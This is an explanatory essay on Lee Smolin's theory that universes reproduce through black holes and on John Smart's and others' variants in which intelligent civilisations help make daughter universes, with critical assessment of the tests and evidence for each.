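# John Smart's cosmological natural selection with intelligence

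## Smolin's theory that universes reproduce through black holes

Cosmological natural selection with intelligence (CNS-I) is the futurist John Smart's name for a group of proposals in which universes reproduce, somewhat as organisms do, and intelligent life takes part in the process. Edge, a website of science essays, describes Smart as a developmental systems theorist who studies accelerating change and chairs the nonprofit Institute for Accelerating Change. He took the idea of reproducing universes from the physicist Lee Smolin, of the Perimeter Institute in Canada, who published it in 1992. In Smolin's original theory, cosmological natural selection (CNS), universes reproduce through black holes and intelligence has no role.

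### Fine-tuning and observer selection

Smolin's theory tries to explain why the constants of physics have the values they do. The standard model of particle physics contains more than 20 numbers that physicists have to measure because no known principle fixes them, and the standard model of cosmology has about fifteen more. According to Smolin's *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* (2004), stable nuclei would not exist and the universe would be hydrogen gas if the neutron were one percent heavier, the electron twice as massive, or the electron's charge twenty percent stronger. The apparent fact that small changes in some constants would leave a universe without stars, chemistry or life is usually called fine-tuning.

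One explanation is observer selection. If a vast number of universes exist with random constants, nearly all of them are barren, and we can only find ourselves in one of the rare ones where life is possible. Physicists call this reasoning the anthropic principle. Smolin objects that no observation could count against it. Whatever astronomers discover, some universe in the collection has that property, and because the theory already implies that ours is rare, even an improbable discovery would not contradict it.

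Defenders of anthropic reasoning cite Steven Weinberg, who argued that if the cosmological constant (the energy of empty space) varied between universes, we should measure a value not far below the one that would stop galaxies from forming. About a decade later, astronomers measured roughly such a value. Smolin, who wanted an explanation that could fail a test, replies that Weinberg's argument depends only on the existence of galaxies, not observers, and that the prediction gets much worse if other constants vary too.

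### From a black hole to a daughter universe

According to general relativity, when a massive star has burned its fuel and collapses, the collapse ends in a singularity, where density becomes infinite and the equations stop working. In the 1960s John Wheeler speculated that quantum effects stop the collapse just before that point and turn it into an expansion, a "bounce". The expanding region opens out behind the black hole's horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, rather than back into our space. This region is a daughter universe, and to anyone inside it the bounce would look like a big bang.

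Wheeler also guessed that the bounce would reset the laws of physics. Smolin proposed that it changes them only slightly, so that a daughter universe starts with nearly its parent's constants. Each change must be too small to noticeably alter how many black holes a universe makes. If the changes were large, the daughters of a universe with many black holes could have any constants, and they would not inherit its tendency to make many black holes.

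A simple example has two types of universe, one that makes 10 black holes and one that makes 100. It starts with a single universe of each type, and every daughter copies its parent exactly.

| Generation | Descendants of the 10-type | Descendants of the 100-type | Share of the 100-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The prolific type can start out rare and still come to outnumber the poor type. If there are a thousand poor universes for each prolific one at the start, the two types are equal in number by the third generation, and in the fourth the prolific type leads ten to one. The poor universes become a vanishing fraction of the whole, even though nothing destroys them and they do not compete with the others for room.

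When small changes in the constants are allowed again, the population also improves. Some daughters of a universe that makes 100 black holes make 101, and some make 99. The first kind leaves more descendants, so over many generations the constants shift toward values that produce more black holes. The shift stops at a local maximum, where almost any small change means fewer black holes. Better values may exist elsewhere, but small changes cannot reach them because the values in between produce fewer black holes.

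In *The status of cosmological natural selection* (2006), Smolin derives from this what he calls the master prediction, which is that if our universe is a typical member of the population, almost no small change to its constants would increase the number of black holes it produces. The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin points out in *On cosmic natural selection* (2006) that Smolin criticises anthropic arguments for assuming that we are typical, then makes that assumption himself. Smolin defends it by arguing that nearly every universe in his population has the predicted property, whereas anthropic arguments have to pick ours out of a small minority.

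### Life as a by-product

The best-understood black holes come from massive stars, which form in giant gas clouds that must first cool to around 5 to 20 degrees above absolute zero. Carbon monoxide does most of the cooling by radiating heat away, while grains of carbon and ice shield the cloud from starlight. On Smolin's account, a universe rich in black holes therefore needs stable carbon and oxygen and long-lived stars, which life also needs. The physicist Paul Sorensen's (2014) letter to *Physics Today*, *Black holes in cosmological natural selection*, likewise describes universes tuned for supernovae as ones that happen to suit life. In Smolin's theory, life doesn't produce any daughter universes itself, a feature that later authors, including Smart, changed.

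Smolin does not count the match between black holes and life as evidence. We could not have observed a universe without carbon, so the abundance of carbon cannot distinguish his theory from the anthropic one. A test has to involve a constant that affects black holes but hardly affects life.

### The neutron-star test

His best candidate is the mass of the strange quark, a heavier relative of the quarks in ordinary matter. A collapsing stellar core that is too light to become a black hole becomes a neutron star, so the lower the maximum mass of neutron stars, the more cores become black holes. The physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown had calculated that if the strange quark is light enough, particles called kaons fill the centre of a neutron star and soften it, so that it can support less weight. Changing the strange quark's mass would barely affect chemistry. CNS therefore implies that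 neutron stars have kaon cores and a low maximum mass. A single neutron star above that maximum would show that the strange quark is too massive for kaon cores. A lighter quark would then yield more black holes, so our universe would not be at a peak of black hole production.

The neutron star mass said to count against Smolin's cosmological natural selection (CNS) has changed over time. In *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories*, Smolin (1997) said that a star of 2.5 solar masses would cleanly refute CNS. In 2004 he put the predicted maximum at 1.6, kept 2.5 as the mass that would certainly refute the theory, and said that anyone fully confident of Bethe and Brown's limit of 1.5 should find any star above that limit troubling. He repeated the 1.6 figure in 2006, when all the well-measured stars lay between 1.3 and 1.45. In *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological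 Natural Selection*, Brown, Lee and Rho (2008) accepted that a star of about 2 solar masses or more would seriously damage or falsify both the kaon calculations and Smolin's hypothesis.

Radio astronomers at Green Bank, West Virginia, then measured the mass of a pulsar, a spinning neutron star that emits regular pulses, at 1.97 ± 0.04 solar masses. According to Physics Today's *Heaviest neutron star*, that was above the limit of almost every model with an exotic core. In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), Smolin raised his limit to 2 solar masses because newer calculations allowed kaon-core stars to be that heavy. He wrote that the pulsar was "just inside the range" and that stars near 2.4 solar masses, if confirmed, would contradict CNS. He repeated the limit of 2 in *Temporal naturalism* (2013). In an interview from about 2019, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 5*,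 he said that he had predicted a limit of 2 in 1992 and that the prediction had narrowly held, although his 2012 paper gives his original limit as 1.6.

Astronomers have since found heavier stars. The pulsar J0740+6620 weighs 2.08 ± 0.07 solar masses, and *Multipolar Magnetic-Field Inference for PSR J0740+6620 with Neural-Network-Accelerated NICER Pulse-Profile Modeling* (2026) still lists it among the most massive known. Its mass was measured from the Shapiro delay, the extra time a pulsar's signals take to pass through its companion's gravity, a method nearly free of systematic error. The highest estimate is for J0952-0607, which Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, put at 2.35 ± 0.11 solar masses. They had to model the light of its faint, heated companion, however, and they warn that such estimates can be misleading. Another pulsar's estimated mass fell from 2.01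 to 1.81 solar masses when radio timing replaced an optical estimate.

Observations rule out the limit of 1.6 solar masses and cast serious doubt on the limit of 2. The Shapiro measurements alone require the maximum neutron star mass to exceed 1.93 solar masses at three-sigma confidence, so a limit of 2 is still barely possible. Including the optically modelled pulsars raises that bound to 2.12, which excludes a limit of 2.

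Bramante and Raj (2024), in *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, checked all of Smolin's tests against current data and concluded that, at face value, one could call the hypothesis falsified. They also doubt that the neutron-star test was ever clear-cut. Astronomers find few compact objects between 2 and 5 solar masses in X-ray binaries. If collapsing stars rarely leave anything in that range, the exact maximum mass of neutron stars may hardly affect the number of black holes. That would weaken the case against CNS, but it would also remove the theory's clearest prediction.

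Smolin's second test concerns inflation, a burst of enormous expansion thought to have happened in the first instants of the universe. Stronger density ripples in the early universe would have made many more black holes, so CNS needs stronger ripples to have an offsetting disadvantage. In the simplest model of inflation they do, because a single number controls both the strength of the ripples and the amount of expansion, and stronger ripples mean an exponentially smaller universe with fewer stars. Bramante and Raj observe that in currently favoured models stronger ripples go with more expansion, so this trade-off does not hold.

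The third test was that few stars should have formed before carbon and oxygen became common.

### Attempts to find a better universe

Several critics have tried to refute CNS by describing a small change that would produce more black holes. Tony Rothman and George Ellis made an early attempt in 1993. According to Smolin, they argued that a universe made only of neutrons would produce more black holes than ours, because no nuclear reactions would delay the collapse of its stars. Smolin answered that without carbon and oxygen, the gas would not cool well enough to form many massive stars. But the first stars formed without either element, which weakens his reply. In 2004 he conceded that massive stars might form efficiently without them, and that if they did, CNS would be wrong.

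Ten years later Jeffery Winkler proposed strengthening gravity, so that matter would fall straight into black holes. Smolin (2014), in *Black holes in cosmological natural selection*, replied that the gravitational constant has units, so it is more meaningful to vary a pure number, *m*, which is the mass of a proton or neutron in units of the Planck mass (the natural mass scale of quantum gravity). Direct collapse requires about 1/*m*³ such particles, or 10⁵⁷, packed into a tiny volume. Raising *m* by one percent lowers that number by only about three percent, which is too little to make direct collapse likely, and it would upset the coincidences that make carbon and oxygen plentiful. A drastically different *m* might produce more black holes, but CNS requires only that our universe be at a local maximum.

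Winkler also suggested a larger share of ordinary matter. Smolin answered that inflation fixes the total energy density, so the extra matter has to replace something. If it replaces dark matter, fewer galaxies may form. If it replaces dark energy, galaxies have more time to collide, and collisions turn cold spiral galaxies into hot elliptical ones that make no massive stars. These are plausible arguments about which effect is larger, but Smolin does not calculate the net number of black holes in his letter, and the master prediction is about that number.

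Vilenkin supports his objection with a calculation. Empty space with a positive cosmological constant has a very low temperature *T*, which rises with the constant. Quantum fluctuations in such a space occasionally form a black hole of mass *M*, at a rate of roughly exp(−*M*/*T*). Today the rate is at most exp(−10⁶¹) in the smallest natural units of volume and time. But if the expansion continues forever, the total number of these black holes is infinite and exceeds the number that stars will ever make. A slightly larger constant would raise the rate exponentially, so by this argument our universe is nowhere near a maximum for black hole production and CNS is false.

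Smolin accepts that Vilenkin's conclusion follows from his assumptions but disputes the assumptions. The argument extrapolates known physics to timescales some 10⁶⁰ times longer than any we have observed, and it needs dark energy to stay constant throughout. The formula assumes that gravity has reached thermal equilibrium, which Smolin argues it never does. It also gives most of the weight to the smallest black holes, for which nobody has a reliable theory. Smolin adds that, given endless time, random fluctuations would assemble more DNA than organisms ever carried, and no one would take that as a refutation of Darwin. *Extending cosmological natural selection*, also from 2006, treats Vilenkin's argument as a serious potential problem that rests on unverified and controversial physics, which seems about right. CNS is open to the same criticism, since a bounce inside a black hole is just as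 far outside anything tested.

In *Cosmic Natural Selection* (2004), the string theorist Leonard Susskind objects that CNS needs singularities to bounce and the constants to pass through the bounce nearly unchanged, although singularities are what physicists understand least. He also holds that black holes do not lose information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a black hole's contents go into a separate universe.

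### CNS and the Webb telescope

The theory attracted little work for years, and its recent revival owes much to Julian Gough, an Irish novelist. He reasoned that the earliest universes must have reproduced in the simplest way, by gas collapsing directly into giant black holes, and that ours would repeat this step early on. On July 8, 2022, four days before the first data release from the James Webb Space Telescope, he predicted that supermassive black holes came first and rapidly drove the formation of stars and galaxies around them, starting within about 100 million years of the Big Bang.

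Webb did find galaxies forming earlier and faster than standard models predicted. One of them, seen 470 million years after the Big Bang, has a black hole nearly as massive as all its stars combined. In Smithsonian magazine's *Earth’s Organisms Developed Via Evolution. Some Theorists Wonder* (2026), the systems biologist and philosopher Johannes Jäger credits Gough with a real prediction and wants his ideas tested and peer-reviewed. In the same article, the cosmologist Stephon Alexander calls the idea beautiful, but notes that standard cosmology might also explain the early black holes, even if its account is not yet complete.

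Finding direct collapse would not single out CNS, because cosmologists had proposed it before Gough for reasons unrelated to reproducing universes. Gough's success also creates a problem for the older version of CNS, because Smolin's third test ruled out abundant early stars. Bramante and Raj think Webb may already have seen such stars, and they add that star formation has never required carbon chemistry. If black holes form readily from hydrogen and helium alone, selection for black holes no longer explains why our universe has so much carbon.

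Bramante and Raj propose a revised version of the theory. They suggest that heavy dark-matter particles gather inside white dwarfs, the burnt-out remains of small stars, and turn them into black holes over about 100 trillion years. More than 75% of the ordinary matter in galaxies would end up in black holes, compared with about 1% in Smolin's version, and experiments could look for the particles. They also drop the master prediction. They note that kestrels given extra eggs end up with fewer grandchildren, so a change that yields more black holes now might likewise yield fewer later. The biology is sound, but a defender of CNS could give the same reply to any counterexample.

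Other recent papers place our universe inside a black hole. Lior Shamir, a computer scientist, examined 263 spiral galaxies in Webb images in 2025 and found 158 turning clockwise and 105 counterclockwise. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries. He suggests that our universe may have inherited the spin of a black hole around it, though he acknowledges that the Milky Way's rotation could be responsible. Enrique Gaztañaga, a cosmologist at the University of Portsmouth, co-wrote a study arguing that our universe emerged inside a black hole. Even if one of them is right, CNS also requires constants to pass from parent to daughter universe with small changes. Nobody has evidence of that, or of any black hole producing a universe. Alexander thinks only a theory of quantum gravity could explain how the constants pass on, and physicists do not have one yet.

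## How Crane, Harrison, Gardner and Smart gave intelligent life a part in reproduction

In Smolin's theory, life is a by-product and adds no daughter universes of its own. Louis Crane in 1994, Edward Harrison in 1995, and James Gardner and John Smart from 2000 proposed instead that intelligent life plays a part in the reproduction of universes. The philosopher Clément Vidal, in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), treats their proposals as versions of a single idea with half a dozen names. Smart calls the whole group CNS with intelligence (CNS-I). The four authors disagree about whether anyone intends to make the new universes and how much the makers control.

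### Crane's black-hole power stations

Crane, a mathematician at Kansas State University, kept Smolin's two assumptions, that black holes produce universes and that the physical constants change slightly in the process. In *Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity* (1994) he added a third assumption, that successful industrial civilisations eventually make black holes.

Scientists would want a few black holes for experiments, but the main motive Crane proposes for making them is energy. Stars are using up the universe's hydrogen, and a civilisation that outlives them will need another fuel. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, a black hole slowly radiates away its mass, and smaller holes are hotter and radiate faster. A very small one would turn any matter that fell into it, including waste, into usable energy. The philosopher Rüdiger Vaas, in *Is there a Darwinian Evolution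 of the Cosmos?*, lists weapons and accelerators among the other possible uses.

The black holes that dead stars leave behind are far too large and cold for this, so a civilisation would have to make its own. Crane suggested a huge sphere of gamma-ray lasers firing at one point, because any number of photons, unlike electrons or protons, can occupy the same state. Crane (2010) gave rough figures in *Stardrives and Spinoza*. A useful black hole would have a radius of a few billionths of a billionth of a metre, weigh about a million tonnes and last for decades or centuries. A solar panel a few hundred kilometres on each side, orbiting close to the Sun, could collect enough energy to make one in a year. The laser and its supporting structure would weigh some ten billion tonnes. Crane warns that quantum gravity might change these results, and he does not treat them as evidence for his principle.

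Daughter universes are a by-product of the black holes a civilisation makes for power. Nobody chooses the new universe's constants, which are inherited with small random changes, as in Smolin's theory. Selection then favours constants that lead to industry as well as to stars. Crane argues that even a few experimental black holes would have this effect over enough generations. If civilisations raise a universe's output from 100 daughters to 101, and universes with and without civilisations start out equally common, those with civilisations outnumber the others by about 20,000 to one after a thousand generations. This assumes that the constants that suit civilisations do not reduce the number of black holes from stars.

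Crane called his proposal the meduso-anthropic principle after the medusa, the free-swimming form of a jellyfish. Medusae produce polyps, which typically live attached to the sea floor, and polyps produce medusae. The two forms look so different that they can be hard to recognize as one species. Crane compared intelligences to medusae, and black holes, with the universes inside them, to polyps. The comparison is loose, because stars make black holes even in universes without intelligent life.

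Crane also speculated, though the principle does not depend on it, that this long refinement would show up in history. He wondered why the Earth has so much fossil fuel, and why physicists did not discover the atomic bomb a few years earlier. But selection can act only on what daughter universes inherit, and it is hard to see how the constants of physics could determine when the atomic bomb was discovered.

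Crane's proposal can also be partly tested. Crane says that the cycle could not exist if artificial black holes were impossible or useless. Capturing natural black holes would not help, because that adds no new universes. A working black-hole power station would confirm that civilisations make black holes, but we still would not know whether black holes make universes.

### Harrison's deliberate creators

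Harrison, a British cosmologist at the University of Massachusetts, proposed that intelligent beings create universes on purpose. His paper, *The Natural Selection of Universes Containing Intelligent Life*, describes a method from the physicists Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven. As Smithsonian magazine's *Phenomena, Comment & Notes* explains it, the makers compress about 10 kilograms of matter into a small black hole, whose interior immediately inflates into a space of its own, joined to ours only through the black hole. When the hole evaporates, the new universe is cut off from ours. Harrison reasoned that if humans can already outline such a method, much more intelligent beings might be able to carry it out.

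He gave three reasons why intelligent beings would want to make a universe. Making one is the only way to prove that they know how, the new universe might be even more hospitable to intelligence, and they might be able to move there when their own becomes uninhabitable. He told the science writer Marcus Chown, in an interview in *Radical science*, that the children of very advanced beings might also make universes for play. Apart from escape, these motives are weaker than Crane's, which is the need for energy, because a civilisation that runs out of energy dies.

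*Life, Intelligence and Multiverse* (2016) objects that Harrison cannot assume that an intelligence necessarily creates universes. But he doesn't need every civilisation to create one. Chown's article assumes that the observable universe has about 10 billion galaxies and that one civilisation in each makes a single universe. That gives 10 billion daughter universes and 10 billion times as many granddaughters. If only one galaxy in a billion produced such a civilisation, there would still be ten daughters. The objection succeeds only if universe-making is extremely rare, perhaps because it is physically impossible.

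Harrison left open how the constants pass from one universe to the next. They might vary at random, as genes do, or the makers might set them, which *Phenomena, Comment & Notes* compares to genetic engineering. Selection gradually produces the fine-tuning if the constants vary at random, but if the makers set them, the makers do most of the fine-tuning and selection explains only why universes with makers are so common.

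Harrison suggested that the process began with a large collection of universes with random laws, nearly all of them lifeless, and that at least one happened to suit life. Its descendants then came to outnumber the rest because no other universe could reproduce. (He allowed that God might have made the first universe suited to life instead.) In Smolin's and Crane's theories, however, a lifeless universe with massive stars also has many daughters. If they are right, intelligent life must make enough universes to be significant compared with the number that stars produce.

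### Gardner's selfish biocosm

James Gardner, whom ProSocial World (2016) describes as an amateur cosmologist, introduced the selfish biocosm hypothesis in a 2000 paper and expanded it in his 2003 book *Biocosm*. The name alludes to Richard Dawkins's selfish gene. Gardner writes about the universe as if it wanted to be copied, as Dawkins did about genes.

In *The Physical Constants as Biosignature*, Gardner (2005) starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that build copies of themselves. Such a machine needs a blueprint, a factory that follows it, a controller that directs the factory, and a duplicator that copies the blueprint into the offspring. Without a duplicator, the machine could build an offspring, but the offspring would have no blueprint and could build nothing. Gardner argues that Smolin's universes lack both a controller and a duplicator.

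In Gardner's version, the continuing evolution of life and technology acts as the controller, and in the very distant future, life that has spread through the cosmos acts as the duplicator. The laws and constants of physics serve as DNA. They are a recipe by which a universe produces intelligent life and a blueprint that this life passes on when it makes new universes.

Smolin's theory may not have the gap that Gardner sees in it. Von Neumann's machine has to copy its blueprint because it assembles its offspring from separate parts. A daughter universe in Smolin's theory grows out of its parent's own matter, and might keep nearly the same constants simply because the bounce disturbs them very little, though nobody knows whether that is so. Gardner says that Smolin conceded he had no mechanism for heredity, but the passage he quotes is milder. Smolin suggests there that the extreme conditions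 could shift a new universe between two of the many states that string theory allows, and adds that nobody has checked whether the resulting changes would be small. Gardner's duplicator also has an unsolved problem, because the makers would need a way to give a new universe the right constants.

Gardner also says less than Crane or Harrison about why a civilisation would create new universes. He calls intelligent life "the reproductive organ of the universe", but a civilisation, unlike an organ, needs a motive to reproduce the universe unless selection has already shaped it for the task. Gardner has to show that selection has done this.

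His 2005 paper offers the life-friendly constants as a test of the hypothesis. He calls this a retrodiction, meaning that the hypothesis implies a fact scientists already knew. He also quotes the view that failing such a test counts against a theory, but passing it does not show that the theory is right. Passing this test is almost automatic, since nobody could observe a universe that ruled out life.

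But Gardner's hypothesis does imply something that observer selection does not. If the constants work like DNA, they should produce intelligence reliably, and not as a rare accident. In his chapter of Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), a book published by NASA, he proposes three ways to check:

- the discovery of intelligent life elsewhere
- software organisms that evolve autonomy and intelligence
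- computers that reach and then exceed human intelligence

Finding a second intelligent species would be evidence that intelligence arises easily, contrary to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that it was extremely unlikely. The tests with computers are much weaker because people build the computers. Even machines that outdid humans at everything would show what one intelligent species can make, not how often such species arise. All three results would also fit just as well with intelligence being common for reasons unrelated to reproducing universes.

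### Smart's evo devo universe

Smart first presented his version in a web essay in 2000. He set it out at length in "Evo Devo Universe?", a chapter of the same NASA book, and returned to it in a Springer chapter in 2019. In the NASA chapter he calls Smolin's theory promising but faults it for giving intelligence no role. In Smolin's theory, selection shapes the constants, which Smart compares to genes. Smart argues that intelligence also influences reproduction in the more complex animals, and that culture and technology do too in humans. He therefore expects that as a universe matures, intelligence will increasingly affect its reproduction. This analogy with animals doesn't show a fault in Smolin's theory, because bacteria reproduce very well without culture, and Smart himself thinks that most universes are the equivalent of bacteria.

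The phrase "evo devo" comes from evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how evolution and the growth of organisms affect each other. In Smart's own usage, evolution is any process that is unpredictable and creates variety, and development is any process that moves in one direction and converges on a predictable result. He attributes natural selection to the interaction of evolution and development, whereas biologists usually treat it as central to evolution.

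Smart's clearest example is identical twins. Their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains differ unpredictably, yet they look alike, mature at similar ages and have similar lifespans. He sees the same pattern in the history of life. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has documented features, such as eyes and jointed limbs, that arose independently in separate lineages. Smart expects fast swimmers on any Earth-like planet to have streamlined fins, because the physics of water favours them, but he expects most other details of the planet's species to be different.

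Smart compares the Big Bang to a germinating seed and the expanding universe to an embryo. Individual outcomes are mostly unpredictable, but he thinks the broad progression from matter to life, culture and technology is developmental and includes reproduction. Constants that would wreck the universe if they changed slightly correspond to the genes that control an embryo's growth, which hardly vary between species because most mutations in them are harmful or fatal. Constants with milder effects correspond to genes that vary more freely, and selection can act on their variation.

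Smart estimates that complex systems are about 95 percent evolutionary and 5 percent developmental. One example he cites is a slime mould in which perhaps 2 to 3 percent of the genes direct development. He admits he does not know why the ratio should hold.

Smart's account of inheritance draws on the biologist Thomas Kirkwood's disposable soma theory of ageing. An organism has limited energy, so it keeps its germ cells (those that become eggs and sperm) in good repair and lets the rest of the body wear out. Smart generalises this into a division of intelligence between seed, organism and environment.

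| | In an animal | In a universe |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | germ cells | constants and initial conditions |
| Organism | the mortal body | the finite, ageing universe |
| Environment | its surroundings | the multiverse |

Smart concludes that no mind survives into a daughter universe. He thinks what a civilisation has learned can reach the next universe only through altered constants or changes to the surrounding multiverse. If minds could cross over, he argues, we should see signs of older intelligence everywhere. He also doesn't expect to find a message hidden in the digits of pi, as in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, because such a message would steer every civilisation towards the same ideas and reduce innovation across the universe.

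Smart uses the two terms loosely. In one paragraph, he describes the seed as developmental and the body as evolutionary, then labels the seed "evo" and the environment "devo". If the seed can be either, the labels are little help in predicting how a universe should behave.

### Smart's differences from Gardner

Smart presents his version as a refinement of Gardner's that differs in three ways. One is where intelligence ends up. Gardner imagines life spreading through the cosmos before it makes new universes, whereas Smart expects advanced intelligence to become ever denser and more efficient until it resembles a black hole. Black holes are also where universes reproduce in Smolin's theory. Smart says that Gardner "champions" Smolin's black holes but overlooks their attraction for intelligence. This is misleading. In his 2005 paper, Gardner praises Smolin for proposing that selection favours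 something specific, but he rejects Smolin's choice of black holes. He considers it a defect of the theory that the constants do not seem tuned to maximise them.

Smart also insists that universes form a branching tree, with a great many simple ones and very few as complex as ours. He reports that Gardner considers a single universe that repeats itself just as likely. Gardner's own chapter broadly supports Smart's account. In it, he speculates that time might loop back so that the universe is its own ancestor, though he also mentions branching loops.

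In the same passage, Smart attributes to Gardner the view that our universe makes the maximum number of black holes. The 2005 paper contradicts this attribution, and the view is much closer to that of Smolin, who puts our universe at a local maximum. Smart rejects the view because organisms must divide their energy between reproducing and maintaining their bodies, and he reasons that a universe likewise should not put everything into black holes.

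Even with such a trade-off, selection would still push the total number of daughter universes towards a peak. In animals, selection tends to favour the brood size that leaves the most descendants in the long run, even if the parents could produce more young at once. Likewise, a universe could have fewer stellar black holes than the maximum and still leave more daughters, if its civilisations made more than enough to replace those lost. Smart's version could therefore survive the heavy neutron stars that count against Smolin's, but it would lose the clearest test that Smolin's theory had.

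The remaining difference is over how much earlier intelligences designed our universe. Smart says that Gardner makes them its designers, which is fair, since the subtitle of *Biocosm* calls intelligent life "the Architect of the Universe". Smart thinks they could have had only a slight influence, and describes them as "Not gods, but ancestors". He argues that no intelligence can foresee all the effects of tampering with a developing system, and that large changes usually kill it. Dog breeding supports him to some extent, since people took a great many generations to turn wolves into chihuahuas.

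Smart also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem does not support his argument, because engineers build working bridges without a complete mathematics. The ancestors in Smart's theory need less skill than Gardner's architects, but his theory relies more on universes inheriting their constants naturally, as they do in Smolin's.

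### From embryos to universes

Most of what is distinctive in Smart's version comes from comparing the universe to an organism. Biologists can predict what an embryo will do next because they have watched many embryos of the same species grow up and reproduce. Smart recommends the same method for other systems, by recording the order of the stages in a life cycle and using it to predict the next stage. But we can observe only one universe, partway through its life cycle, and nobody has seen a universe reproduce or die. The example of the twins depends on comparing two organisms, and nobody has compared our universe with a sibling, so we can't tell which of its features would recur and which are accidents.

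Smart concedes much of this. He writes that models like his proceed more from ignorance and assumption than from knowledge, and that biologists have the great advantage of many living forms to compare. He hopes computer simulations will eventually let scientists draw a family tree of possible universes. Such simulations could show which constants lead to stars or life, but their programmers would have to assume how universes pass on their constants, because nobody has observed it.

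Predictable stages are not a sign of development in the biological sense. Smart can point to stars, smaller systems that astronomers have observed many times and that do pass through predictable stages. An astronomer who knows a star's mass and composition can say roughly how it will end. But a star's life follows from gravity and nuclear physics, with no inherited programme to guide it. Smart counts any predictable, directional and convergent process as at least a candidate for development, a criterion so broad that it would include a cup of tea cooling to room temperature.

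An embryo differs from the tea because it carries instructions from ancestors that reproduced. Smart argues from development to replication when he writes that a developmental universe must have some mechanism of replication. But the predictable parts of cosmic history can't count as development in the embryo's sense until someone shows that universes replicate.

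## How Smart's developmental singularity is supposed to lead to a new universe

In *Evo Devo Universe?*, his chapter in the NASA book, Smart proposes a way for universes to replicate. He predicts that every successful civilisation will turn itself into a developmental singularity, an extremely dense computer that resembles a black hole. These objects would later merge, undergo natural selection and produce new universes. He thinks computing could reach its physical limits within hundreds of years, so the process might start soon on Earth.

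### STEM compression

Smart calls the trend behind this prediction STEM compression, after space, time, energy and matter. He claims that the most advanced computation uses less and less of all four per step and packs them more and more densely. He describes the leading edge of complexity as moving from matter spread throughout the universe to galaxies, stars, the surfaces of certain planets, cities and now computers. Each stage took up less space than the one before, and the later stages followed one another more and more quickly.

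His main numerical evidence comes from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric*, proposes to measure complexity by the free energy (energy available to do work) that flows through each gram of a system per second. Smart reproduces these earlier estimates of his:

| System | Ergs per second per gram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 |
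| Sun | 2 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Modern society | 500,000 |
| Intel 8080 chip (1970s) | 10¹⁰ |
| Pentium II chip (1990s) | 10¹¹ |

The Sun ranks below a houseplant on this measure because its output is spread over an enormous mass. Smart treats the measure as a rough guide to how fast a system can learn. He expects self-improving computers to reach 10¹², and suggests they could then repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in about 50 years.

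But a high energy flow does not require learning. The tungsten filament of an old 60-watt light bulb weighs about 20 milligrams, so its energy flow is about 3 × 10¹⁰ ergs per second per gram, between the values for the two chips.

A chip's score also depends on which parts one counts. The Pentium's figure equals 10 kilowatts per gram. Processors of that period drew a few tens of watts, so the figure can cover only a few milligrams of silicon. A 10-kilogram desktop computer drawing 100 watts would score 100,000, a little less than a human brain.

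Chaisson's values for plants and animals describe organisms that feed, repair and reproduce themselves, and a chip does none of this. A fair comparison would include the power stations and factories that keep computers running, but those are part of human society, which Chaisson lists separately. Smart acknowledges that computers depend on society to reproduce, and expects future ones to maintain themselves. Nobody knows how much a self-maintaining computer would weigh or what its value would be on Chaisson's measure.

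The claim about efficiency has better support. Seth Lloyd noted in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that the area a computer needs to store one bit had shrunk by a factor of 100 million in fifty years. Even so, chips may not be more efficient than living cells. Reilly and Lloyd estimate in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) that one operation in a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, roughly 600 times the energy of a strong chemical bond in a cell. If making or breaking a bond counts as an operation, one human body processes about as much information as all the world's computers. This count is generous, since most of those reactions do nothing like arithmetic, but it shows that whether computers rank above biology depends on what counts as an operation.

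Neither trend points to black holes. Smaller transistors put more components into each gram of silicon, but they don't make the silicon denser. The Earth would have to shrink to a radius of about 9 millimetres to become a black hole. Smart argues that each stage of complexity uses weaker binding forces than the last, from nuclear forces to chemical bonds to the flow of electrons, and that gravity is the weakest of all. But gravity is weak only between individual particles. In a black hole it overwhelms every other force, so the final step would reverse the trend.

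Chaisson (2013) is more cautious than Smart. In *Future Evolution*, he expects new forms of complexity to emerge and perhaps supplant humanity, but he distrusts forecasts and regards evolution as unpredictable even in principle. He also warns that ever denser chips will eventually risk burning up, and that waste heat from human energy use could warm the Earth by about 3°C within a few hundred years. A civilisation that kept packing its computing into less space would have to get rid of its waste heat. Smart concedes that STEM compression needs to become much more quantifiable and predictive.

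### Black holes as computers

Smart's case for black holes also relies on Lloyd's calculation of the physical limits of any computer. Quantum mechanics requires an average energy of at least πħ/2Δ*t* to flip a bit in a time Δ*t*, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second. If a one-kilogram computer used all its mass for computing, *E* would be *mc*², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Memory is limited by entropy, a measure of how many states a system can be in. Lloyd compared a one-kilogram computer that fills a litre with one that has collapsed into a black hole.

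| | One litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Memory in bits | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Time to send a signal across, divided by time to flip a bit | about 10¹⁰ | about 0.2 |

Compressing the litre-sized computer into a black hole doesn't make it faster, because its energy stays the same, and leaves it with less than a trillionth of the memory. But communication within it is much faster relative to computation. In the litre-sized computer, a bit could flip ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other, whereas in the black hole a signal gets across in less time than a bit takes to flip. Smart concludes that black holes are the most efficient learning systems possible. Lloyd concludes only that compression helps with calculations that need little memory and must be done one step at a time. A brain does the opposite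 kind of computing, with some 100 trillion connections working in parallel.

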